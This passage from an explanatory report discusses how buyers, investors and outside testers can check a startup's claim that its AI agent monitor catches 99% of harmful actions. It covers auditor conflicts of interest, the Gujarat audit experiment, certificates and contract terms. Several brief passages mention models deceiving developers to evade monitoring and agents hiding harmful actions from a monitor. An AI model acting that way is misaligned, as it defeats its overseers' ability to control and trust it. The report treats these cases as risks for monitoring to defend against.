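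### Wickergate with its own model

Training a model would change Wickergate's legal position in the EU at a much smaller scale than in California. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the EU threshold of 10²³ operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours and costs around $140,000. California's threshold of 10²⁶ costs a thousand times as much, or $140 million. Newer chips may lower both costs, but the ratio stays the same. Wickergate plans to spend $600,000 a year on computing for research, enough to reach the EU threshold about four times. Its whole $6 million seed round would buy about 4% of the computing needed to reach California's.

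A model that only sorts agents' commands into harmful and harmless would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose in the EU. A coding model that Wickergate trained from scratch and then adapted for monitoring probably would count, even if used only in the company's own product. Fine-tuning someone else's open model is easier, because under the Commission's guidelines a company normally takes on the developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

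Suppose Wickergate later raised enough money to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, while its sales were still $15 million a year. Under California law, it would become a frontier developer, but not a large one. It would have to publish the short report when it released the model. The ban on false statements would cover a claim such as "our model cannot escape human control", because the law lists evading control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The company would face no fine under SB 53 for breaking the ban, but investors who had relied on the claim could still sue for fraud.

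Wickergate would also have to report critical safety incidents. Mayer Brown (2025) describes one kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Wickergate's four researchers set up tests to provoke this behaviour, and what a model does in such a test is exempt from reporting. If the model did it during ordinary use, the company would have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The state publishes only anonymised summaries, so customers relying on the monitor to catch such behaviour would not learn from them that Wickergate's own model had evaded it. Wickergate would have to tell customers itself if its advertising still implied that the monitor worked on deceptive models.

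## Outside testers, certificates and their conflicts of interest

The law lets Wickergate collect the evidence for its 84% figure itself, but everyone who ran the test depends on the company's sales. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's system. It doesn't depend on the developer's sales in the same way, but the developer usually pays for the test and hopes for a good result.

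### Getting an outside test

The best-known evaluators mostly test the largest developers' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of the most capable AI systems. These assessors choose their jobs partly by how risky a system is and how much they would learn from it. A monitor made by twelve people would rank low on both, so Wickergate would probably have to pay a commercial firm. Many security firms already sell penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into a client's systems. Suppose one agrees to test the monitor for $50,000.

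The tester should write the harmful actions used in the test. If Wickergate supplies them, the tester can check the arithmetic but not whether the engineers left out the hard cases. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to choose the measures and companies to promise not to train their systems on the test material.

The contract should also settle who can publish the report. Most AI testing contracts are confidential, and some developers don't name the evaluator. If Wickergate can keep a report private, it can hire three testers and publish only the best score, just as it could with its own tests. It would gain most by finding a tester who counts late alarms as catches.

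### How a tester's judgement can bend

The most direct conflict of interest arises when a tester's pay depends on the result. Suppose the tester gets $30,000 for the work and another $20,000 if the monitor catches at least 90% of the test cases in time. If the monitor catches 178 of 200 in time and raises late alarms on another 14, the tester would earn the bonus by deciding that two of the late alarms were early enough.

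A flat fee removes the bonus, but the tester can still hope for repeat business. If Wickergate needs two tests a year for three years, the contracts are worth $300,000, and a harsh first report puts $250,000 of that at risk, even if nobody threatens the tester. A firm with many clients could afford to lose Wickergate, but it would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because the next client also chooses its own tester.

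A start-up that is short of cash might offer a tester shares instead of a fee. At the $30 million valuation, a $50,000 fee would equal about 0.17% of Wickergate. If a good report helps the company sell shares at twice the price, the tester's shares double in value.

Testers may also sell the client something else. A firm that tests a developer's safeguards and hopes to sell it a monitor has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep the customer, and a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a worried customer is more likely to buy. These biases needn't cancel out. If the developer buys the monitor, the firm would be testing its own product in any later test that covers it.

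Individual testers can have conflicts of interest even when their employer has none. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that companies which would face audits often hire away the few people qualified to do them. A tester who hopes to work for a client later has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

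Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. That July, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company launched three days earlier. According to the report, Gray Swan sold compliance tools that seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require.

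Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and remain as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". It said that its products were not designed to meet the bill's audit requirements, that its business didn't depend on the bill and that it would never become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million.

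The critics had a point even if Hendrycks sincerely believed in the bill, because a company can adapt its products to a market that a law creates. Giving up the shares removed the financial conflict, but he kept a tie to a company he wanted to succeed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody learned whether it would have brought Gray Swan any customers.

*Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by November, Hendrycks was also advising Elon Musk's AI company xAI for $1 a year and Scale AI, which labels training data for developers, for $12. He said he had no equity from these roles. Token pay is a simple safeguard that outsiders can understand if they know about the role. But they had to piece together his role at Gray Swan from differing accounts. Pirate Wires called him a co-founder, Goldman called him an investor,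 and the company called him an adviser. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would avoid this confusion.

### When a developer buys the tester

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software looks for weaknesses in AI systems. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites data that valued Promptfoo at $119 million after a funding round the year before.

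A company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's would now be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. Promptfoo promised to keep supporting its customers and maintaining its open-source software. This helps because anyone can read the code and run the tests, but customers still can't see which tests its staff decide not to write. There is no evidence that Promptfoo has favoured OpenAI, before or since the acquisition announcement.

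The prospect of being bought can influence a testing company long before anyone makes an offer. A founder who owns 20% of the company would receive almost $24 million if it sold for $119 million, far more than she could earn from fees. The likely buyers include the large developers whose systems she tests. Investors in a start-up usually expect it to be sold or listed eventually, so she can't easily rule out a sale. A non-profit has no shares to sell, though its staff can still leave to work for a developer.

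### What testers promise

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives four rules, which it describes as some of the details of a longer internal policy:

- Apollo accepts no work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
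- It accepts no work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market price for tests, arguing that evaluators should be fairly compensated. This policy dates from November 2025, two months before Apollo became a public benefit corporation with a product team.

None of the four rules mentions selling a monitor to a developer that Apollo tests. The sale wouldn't make the test fee depend on the result, and it is neither a grant nor an investment. The recusal rule covers financial interests in the organisation under test, not employees' shares in Apollo, even though those shares would rise in value if the developer bought the monitor. The ban on misrepresentation would forbid a dishonest report, but the harder problem is that an honest tester could give a valued customer the benefit of the doubt.

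Apollo may have private rules that cover this, and there is no evidence that it has sold Watcher, its monitor for coding agents, to a developer it tests. It could publish another rule to cover this case, such as refusing to test any company that buys Watcher or naming such customers in its reports. Refusal would be expensive because the largest developers are likely customers for both services.

Apollo Research's *Our blog* describes Hobbhahn's Senate testimony as explaining why tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. Apollo gains if people believe this, because it sells a monitor. But it was already writing about audits for misaligned AI in 2023, before it had a monitor to sell, so its concern can't have come from wanting to sell one.

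METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced agents, avoids the problem by not charging. It is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It discloses in its reports any conflicts it couldn't remove. But developers give it significant free use of their models, which it needs for its tests, research and engineering.

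METR also depends on developers for access. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 as partnerships. METR made the other three without a company's involvement, and all concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which outsiders can download. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review private evidence. According to METR, the companies decided which private evidence it could publish but had no editorial control. A company could therefore have kept an embarrassing fact out of the report without editing METR's conclusions.

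Doing without fees is expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that it has to compete with the leading developers for expert staff. She says this expertise matters because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. Wickergate couldn't copy METR's funding model, and few donors would pay to have its monitor tested.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, wants independent audits to become normal but doesn't plan to conduct any. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on policy.

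| Source of conflict | Apollo's published rules | METR's published policy | Proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on results | Refuses it | Takes no pay for risk assessments | Ban it |
| Hope of repeat business | No rule; charges market price | No fees to lose, but needs access | Limit reliance on any one client and look for other payers |
| Other money from the client | Refuses grants and investments | Refuses company money; accepts free use of models | Disclose all financial ties |
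| Shares held by staff | Keeps those people out of the test | Reduces conflicts or discloses them | Lead auditors hold no direct stake; others disclose theirs |
| Selling the client other services | No rule | Sells companies no products | Keep audits strictly separate from other work |
| Staff moving to or from clients | No rule | General promise to reduce or disclose conflicts | Waiting periods in both directions |

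Limiting a tester's reliance on any one client is hard when it has few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. A tester that earned the same amount from every client would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. METR has worked with five developers on pilot risk assessments. A commercial tester that served only those five would get an average of 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI might need a higher limit.

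AVERI has conflicts of its own. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million, partly from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for auditors to check. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts money from current non-executive employees of leading developers. Ralston, whose fund invested in Apollo, has given money to both AVERI and METR. The paper's many co-authors include staff from Apollo, METR and the AI Underwriting Company, some of whom could gain if companies bought more audits. All of this is public, and readers can check the arguments without trusting the people who made them. But so few people work on AI testing that those who write its rules often know, fund or employ one another.

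### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay a tester comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly reports by private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company does with its outside testers.

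The old system's rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant. The researchers concluded that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

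The experiment covered 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

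Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants were above the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audits under the old system wrongly reported that a plant had met the standard.

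Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to file such a false report. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance.

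The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Re-checks do little if clients can still shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

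### What carries over to AI testing

Clients choose and pay AI testers, the same basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The experiment also casts doubt on rules that only limit how much an auditor relies on any one client. A Gujarat firm with one team and a full load of 15 clients paying equal fees got under 7% of its fees from each, well within the limits other professions use, but its clients as a group could still prefer lenient auditors.

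Re-checking should be easier for software than for smoke. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but Wickergate can keep version 2.3 and its test logs, so another tester could repeat the same cases. Suppose a tester wrongly counted all 14 late alarms as catches. A second tester who re-examined 40 of the 200 cases, picked at random, would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 14. This works only if the contract defines a late alarm beforehand. Otherwise, the two testers could disagree without either being dishonest.

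Central payment is harder to copy. If 50 companies selling AI monitors each paid $50,000 into a pool, it could fund 50 tests at $40,000 each ($2 million), full re-checks of ten of them ($400,000) and administration ($100,000). Companies of Wickergate's size could afford this, but one that expected a bad result would refuse to join unless a regulator or its customers insisted. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

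Random assignment also needs enough testers to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the experiment each year, but a developer might find only one or two specialised evaluators who can test the most capable models for a given risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest other payers, such as insurers, regulators' funds, industry levies or the businesses that use AI. They don't recommend one because the evidence is limited, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

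Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI testing is changing in a way their experiment didn't cover. In September 2026 Apollo argued that outside testers need to work inside developers with the same access as employees, because testing only finished models couldn't have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Such evaluators would see much more, but they'd also become something like colleagues. The Gujarat auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, so their honesty under better incentives is weak evidence of how people would behave if they shared an office with the staff they assess.

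### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask a start-up for certificates, which are easier to get than an independent test. The certificates mostly cover how a company is run.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open about Wickergate |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm's opinion on the controls that protect customers' data; a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months | Whether the monitor catches harmful actions |
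| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a system for managing AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities and risk reviews | What miss rate the company considers acceptable |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Whether an AI agent meets the AI Underwriting Company's standard, which includes controls and technical tests | The miss rate on a particular customer's mix of incidents |
| AI insurance | Payment for specified losses, up to a limit | Losses above the limit or outside the policy |

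A company could hold all four certificates and still advertise a false 99% figure. Brundage and colleagues describe ordinary security audits such as SOC 2 as mature, while checks on risks specific to AI are much less developed. When Apollo published its conflict rules, it was working towards SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 42001. Those would reassure a client that Apollo protects confidential information, but not that its tests can detect a deceptive model.

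Certificates can also be unreliable. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software to help companies pass security audits such as SOC 2. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the process normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised to finish it in days. In 2026 an anonymous group alleged that most of the audits were fake, and that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

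Delve's chief executive responded by calling the source a hacker. The company said on 4 April that it couldn't comment earlier because of "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations", according to Infinity Compliance. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Customers' doubts led to a class action, in which the allegations haven't been proved. Reports on similar start-ups that use the same software would share a lot of wording, so identical text alone doesn't prove that nobody checked anything. Identical test results for different companies would be much stronger evidence.

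The allegations resemble what happened in Gujarat, where audits cost less than the work they supposedly included. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report can ask which firm signed it, how long the tests lasted and what they found. A Type II report that appears a week after the company bought its compliance software can't cover several months of controls unless someone was already keeping records.

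### Insurers as payers

Insurers have a better reason than most to want an accurate figure for the monitor's miss rate. Suppose an insurer promises Wickergate's customers $20,000 for each harmful action the monitor misses. If 100 customers each face 24 harmful actions a year, a 1% miss rate would cost the insurer $480,000 a year, and a 16% miss rate would cost about $7.7 million. An insurer that believed the 99% claim when the true miss rate was 16% would underestimate its payouts by about $7.2 million a year, so it would gladly pay $50,000 for a test first.

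However, the insurer has a financial interest only in the losses its policy covers. If the policy pays at most $1 million and a customer loses $5 million, the insurer doesn't bear the other $4 million. It has even less reason to care about harm to the public that no policy covers. Insurers have also asked to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests, so a customer shouldn't assume that its existing policy covers losses from a failed monitor.

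An insurer that also writes the standard has conflicting incentives. The AI Underwriting Company loses money if its standard lets bad products through, which gives it a reason to keep the standard strict. But it could also attract more customers by making the standard easier to meet, and if it made the standard too easy, large claims might not arrive for years.

### What the law asks of auditors

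Accountants who audit listed companies in the United States work under much stricter rules than AI testers. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that registers these auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. The Act also restricts the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

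An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made the largest AI developers hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed, according to the California State Assembly. The law now requires only disclosure about outside testing.

The European Union goes further, though not for companies like Wickergate. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most powerful models to obtain independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can more easily show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. Most developers of systems for the high-risk uses that the Act lists can do this assessment themselves, although Kahn describes it as external. Where the Act requires an outside body, that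 body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and it can't sell consultancy that conflicts with its role.

### A contract for Wickergate

No law will make Wickergate's tester independent, so the founders have to do it by contract. They could adapt several of the proposals at little cost:

> Wickergate will pay the tester $50,000, half on signing and half on delivery of the report, whatever the result. The tester will write 200 new harmful actions, and will define "harmful action" and "timely alarm" before running version 2.3. Wickergate can correct factual errors within ten days, and the report will include any objections it still has. The tester can publish the full report without Wickergate's consent, after removing details that would help an attacker. A second tester, chosen by the mission director, will re-check 40 cases picked at random. For a year after the report,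 the tester will not buy Wickergate's shares, sell it anything else or hire its staff, and nobody who worked on the test will take a job at Wickergate.

The re-check might cost another $10,000, bringing the total to $60,000, or 1.5% of Wickergate's yearly costs. The founders will probably object most to the publication clause, since they have to sign before they know the result. They could ask for 30 days to fix the monitor before the tester publishes. That would be reasonable if the report gave both the original score and any later one.

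Even with the contract, the tester may hope for repeat business. Wickergate could reduce that incentive by hiring the tester for three yearly tests at once, with no right to cancel because of a bad result. The tester then wouldn't lose work by writing a harsh first report, although it might soften its findings towards the end of the third year, when the contract comes up for renewal. The founders could avoid that by agreeing at the start that a different firm will do the fourth test.

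## How buyers and investors can check a claim

A contract like the one for Wickergate's tester requires the founders' agreement, so a buyer who sees the 99% figure on the website, or an investor who reads it in a pitch, may have no outside report to consult. Both can still do most of the checking themselves by following the same six steps.

1. Get the claim in writing, with the harm, the setting and the count behind the percentage. Nobody can test or enforce a salesperson's remark that the tool "catches basically everything".
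2. Ask for the test protocol and the result of every test, including abandoned ones. "How many times have you measured this?" is a good opening question.
3. Confirm that the company tested the version now on sale, at the settings the customer will use.
4. Speak to customers the company did not pick.
5. Run a blind test, in which the company doesn't know which cases are the test.
6. Put the claim into the contract.

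The steps are roughly in order of cost, and the early ones are often enough to check a claim. Wickergate's own records show that the monitor flagged 178 of 200 harmful actions in time, or 89%, so anyone who reached the second step would have learned that the 99% figure was wrong.

The third step requires knowing the monitor's setting as well as its release number. A monitor can be strict or lax, and a company could measure its miss rate on the strict setting and its false-alarm rate on the lax one. Suppose the strict setting misses 1% of harmful actions and flags 20% of harmless ones, while the lax setting misses 11% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. The company could then advertise "misses 1%, false alarms 1%" using two accurate measurements, even though neither setting achieves both rates.

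### Questions for the company and its customers

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* suggests that buyers use the terms of Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies, the hospital software company, as questions for any supplier of generative AI. Pieces must tell customers about the known risks of its products, how people misuse them, what training staff need, and anything else a user reasonably needs to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. It must also disclose financial arrangements with anyone who endorses its products.

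In Wickergate's case, buyers and investors can ask what makes the monitor miss more, how they would notice it getting worse, and whether anyone who recommends it gets a discount or owns shares.

A company naturally refers buyers to its happiest customers, and a dishonest company can invent them. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, by Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, notes that the SEC accused the founder of Joonko, a recruiting start-up, of fabricating testimonials about its technology.

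A buyer is safer asking for the whole customer list and choosing whom to call. If Wickergate has 20 customers and five are fictitious, a buyer who calls five at random has an 81% chance of picking at least one fictitious customer. Five chosen by the founders would probably include none. If a company has promised its customers confidentiality, it can ask all of them whether they are willing to talk, and the buyer can ask how many refused. Customers who cancelled are often the most useful to talk to.

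The best question to ask these customers is how many harmful actions they found by means other than the monitor, because a customer who has never looked doesn't know what the monitor misses.

### A blind test of the 99%

Suppose a software company is about to buy the monitor. Its head of security writes 200 harmful actions, with the mix based on the company's past incidents. Over two weeks, she scatters them through the ordinary work of the company's coding agents, running them on copies of its servers with dummy passwords. Wickergate knows the dates of the test but not which actions she planted. She also hides the list from the manager who proposed the purchase, because he would like the test to go well.

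Before starting, both sides sign a page defining a harmful action. To avoid arguments, she counts any alarm as a catch, even a late one, which is the reading most favourable to Wickergate.

The monitor misses nine. If it really caught 99%, it would miss two of the 200 on average, and the chance of nine or more misses would be

P(9 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 8 ≈ 0.0002

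or about 2 in 10,000. This isn't the probability that the claim is true. It means that a monitor as good as the advertised one would almost never do this badly. The observed miss rate is 4.5%, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%.

Wickergate might answer that some of the nine missed actions were harmless. If it got three of them excluded, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions would still have only a 1.5% chance of missing six or more of the remaining 197. If it got six excluded, the chance of missing three or more of the remaining 194 would be 31%, which is too high to reject the claim. Both sides therefore have to sign the definition of a harmful action before anyone sees the results.

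A failed test doesn't show that Wickergate lied. Its engineers may have tested easier cases, or they may never have seen agents that work the way the customer's do. The reason hardly matters to a customer deciding whether to buy, but it matters more to an investor, who is also judging the founders.

The head of security should then count again using the definition she cares about. If another 15 alarms came after the damage, the monitor failed to flag 24 of 200 in time, or 12%. This is close to the 22 in Wickergate's own records, which she could have obtained with an email.

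### Why a true 99% may still disappoint

Now suppose the 99% figure is true, and a larger customer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Actions a day | Share flagged | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 99% | about 10 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 1% | about 1,000 |

About one alert in 100 is real. If staff spend two minutes on each alert, the reviews take 34 hours a day, which is more than four full-time jobs, for a tool that costs $50,000 a year. Most customers would skim the alerts instead of hiring that many people. If tired reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the real alerts, the customer would stop about five harmful actions a day instead of ten. Letting the monitor block actions automatically would avoid the reviews, but false alarms would interrupt the agents 1,000 times a day.

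For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Wickergate's test on 5,000 harmless actions is too small to measure a rate that low reliably, because a monitor that good would raise only 0.5 false alarms on average. The customer can check this half of the problem more easily, since it produces 100,000 mostly harmless actions every day and can run the monitor silently for a week and count the alerts.

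The alerts also tend to come in clumps. If 600 of the 1,000 come from one nightly script, the customer can exempt the script and cut the number of alerts by 60%, but an agent could then hide something harmful in it.

### Cheaper checks for a small buyer

Wickergate's test of 200 cases cost about $34,000, and few buyers would spend that much to check a $50,000-a-year tool. A smaller test can still reveal gross exaggeration. The table shows how often a test of each size would reject a monitor, for three true catch rates.

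| Cases planted | Reject if it misses | True rate 99% | True rate 97% | True rate 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 1.7% | 12% | 66% |
| 50 | 3 or more | 1.4% | 19% | 92% |
| 200 | 6 or more | 1.6% | 56% | over 99.9% |

Fifty cases take perhaps 25 hours to write. They would very probably expose a monitor like Wickergate's, as long as the buyer counts late alarms as misses, but they usually wouldn't reveal that a company had rounded 97% up to 99%. A small buyer can probably accept that, because its agents attempt few harmful actions and the difference is one extra miss in every 50.

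Some checks take little money or effort. A buyer can run the monitor on last year's incidents from its own logs, even if there were only six. It can look at archived copies of the company's website to see whether the claimed figure has changed and whether the company explained why. Four small buyers can each write 50 test cases and share the results, unless the software licence forbids it, as some do. A buyer without time for these checks can ask for a monthly contract and keep reviewing its agents' work until it has its own record of what the monitor misses.

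### What no test before purchase can show

A test of 200 cases has only an 18% chance of finding a weakness that affects one harmful action in 1,000. The larger customer above, with ten harmful actions a day, would encounter it three or four times a year. The 3/n rule puts a ceiling on the failure rate, but with 200 cases that ceiling is 1.5%, which is too high to reassure a buyer much.

Other failures arise only after the customer signs. The customer may switch to newer coding agents, the rented model may change, and attackers have more reason to study the monitor once many companies use it.

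The head of security could also plant only the harmful actions she thought of, and an agent trying to deceive the monitor might choose others. It is worth asking a colleague to play the agent, but even a clever colleague is a weak stand-in for a system trained on the published work about such monitors. Some of the checking therefore has to happen after the purchase, and the contract must give the customer the rights needed to do it.

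### Putting the claim into the contract

A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true, with a remedy if it isn't. A small company can't offer a large remedy. A lost database might cost a customer more than Wickergate earns in a year, so Wickergate would want to cap its liability, perhaps at a year's fees.

A buyer can learn something from whether a seller accepts even a small remedy. Suppose the contract refunds the $50,000 if the monitor misses three or more of 50 new cases. A seller whose monitor really catches 99% would expect to lose about $700 per contract, while one whose monitor catches 89% would expect to lose about $46,000 and would not want to sign. A refusal is therefore useful evidence even if the buyer doesn't plan to run the test, although an honest founder may also refuse because of the paperwork or on a lawyer's advice.

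The most detailed public models for these terms come from government purchasing. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for most US federal agencies, and its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has applied to new tenders since the end of September 2025. An agency must test the AI it is offered "to the greatest extent practicable". Its contracts must let it keep testing, for example every three or six months, on data that resemble real use and that the supplier can't see.

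An agency may let the supplier run these tests, but it must supervise them closely and, where practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The contract can't stop officials from sharing the supplier's testing methods or results within the agency. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to insist that each new version meet a performance standard before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails.

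The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has been drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the March draft covered performance standards and changes to the system, and took precedence over the seller's own terms of sale. Industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June revision that no longer requires suppliers to hand over trade secrets and charges them for the cost of removing their systems only if they fail to fix a problem after written notice. The accounting firm BDO expects the clause to increase incident reporting (*Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*). GSA took comments on the revision until early August.

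Private buyers can copy any part of these rules. A customer paying $50,000 has little influence over a large software company, but would account for 5% of Wickergate's sales in a year when the company sold $1 million.

| Term | What a customer could ask Wickergate to sign | Federal model |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The monitor flags at least 158 of 200 of the customer's test cases (79%) in time | OMB encourages performance standards |
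| Audit right | The customer may test twice a year, with cases Wickergate has not seen, and may share the results with anyone | OMB requires regular tests, but protects sharing only inside the agency |
| Changes | Wickergate gives 14 days' notice of a new release or rented model, and restores the old one if the new one fails | OMB encourages going back to an older version and suggests notice of new features |
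| Incident notice | Within 72 hours, Wickergate reports any miss at another customer that could happen here too | BDO expects reporting duties in GSA's clause |
| Exit | After two failed tests the customer may cancel, get a refund for unused months and keep its alarm history in a usable format | OMB requires protection against becoming locked in |

The warranty uses 79% because that is the bottom of Wickergate's published range. A monitor that really catches 84% would still catch fewer than 158 of 200 (79%) by chance in about one test in 40. With two tests a year, it would fail at least one in about 5% of years. Letting the customer leave only after a second failure makes the term fair enough to sign.

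Wickergate may be unable to keep its promise to restore an old version, because its supplier can withdraw the model it rents. The customer should ask what would happen then, as it might have only a right to cancel.

### What investors can ask to see

An investor can see more than a customer because founders who need money will usually share their files. Rhinesmith and colleagues advise investors to examine the substance behind statements about AI tools and to consider hiring specialists to do it.

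The specialist should start with the raw test logs, not a summary, and rerun 20 cases picked at random. She can also check whether the log is complete by comparing it with the supplier's bills, since every test of Wickergate's monitor sends billed requests to the rented model. If the log lists three tests and the bills show eleven bursts of requests of similar size, she should ask about the other eight, which may be demonstrations or a large customer's busy week.

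An investor learns little from a demonstration if the company chooses the cases and the time. As the allegations about Nate suggest, a person may be secretly doing the work. Investors can test for this by bringing their own cases, choosing the time without warning and sending 500 at once, because a hidden worker who can keep up with single purchases could not complete 500 in five minutes.

Investors should get bank statements directly from the bank and confirmations directly from customers. Joonko's founder allegedly sent an investor a forged bank statement. An investor can also watch the founder log in to the company's account, and can call customers through their switchboards instead of a number the founder supplies. A phone call may not be enough if the customer is part of the fraud, as prosecutors allege happened at iLearningEngines, so the specialist should also look for money that the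 company sent to a customer and that came back as revenue.

An investor or donor who cares about the research needs proof of that spending too. Invoices will confirm the computing total in Wickergate's annual report but won't show which team used it, so the specialist also needs usage records by team and the researchers' time records. Asking one researcher, without a founder present, what she worked on last month also helps. If she spent the month on a customer's false alarms, it doesn't count under the report's list of exclusions.

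### Warranties in the share purchase

An investor who wants a company to promise that its advertised figure is true has to write that promise into the contract, because the usual forms don't include one. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry body, publishes model documents that many lawyers start from. Its model share purchase agreement (NVCA, 2024) has an optional clause on generative AI, in which the company promises that it follows the licence terms of other firms' AI tools, keeps confidential information out of them, and hasn't put its ownership of important work at risk by using them. Wickergate could truthfully make all three promises even if its advertised 99% figure were false.

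In a more useful clause, headed "Disclosure", the company promises that its warranties and closing certificates contain no untrue statement of a material fact. NVCA notes that investors may recover more easily under this clause than under Rule 10b-5, because they don't have to show that the founders knew the statement was false. However, the clause covers only the agreement and the certificates, and the 99% figure was in the pitch. An investor who relies on a figure in the pitch should have it copied into the agreement.

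The best pattern is in the part of the model meant for drug companies, which promise that the protocols and results they have shown investors are accurate and complete. Adapted for Wickergate, it might read:

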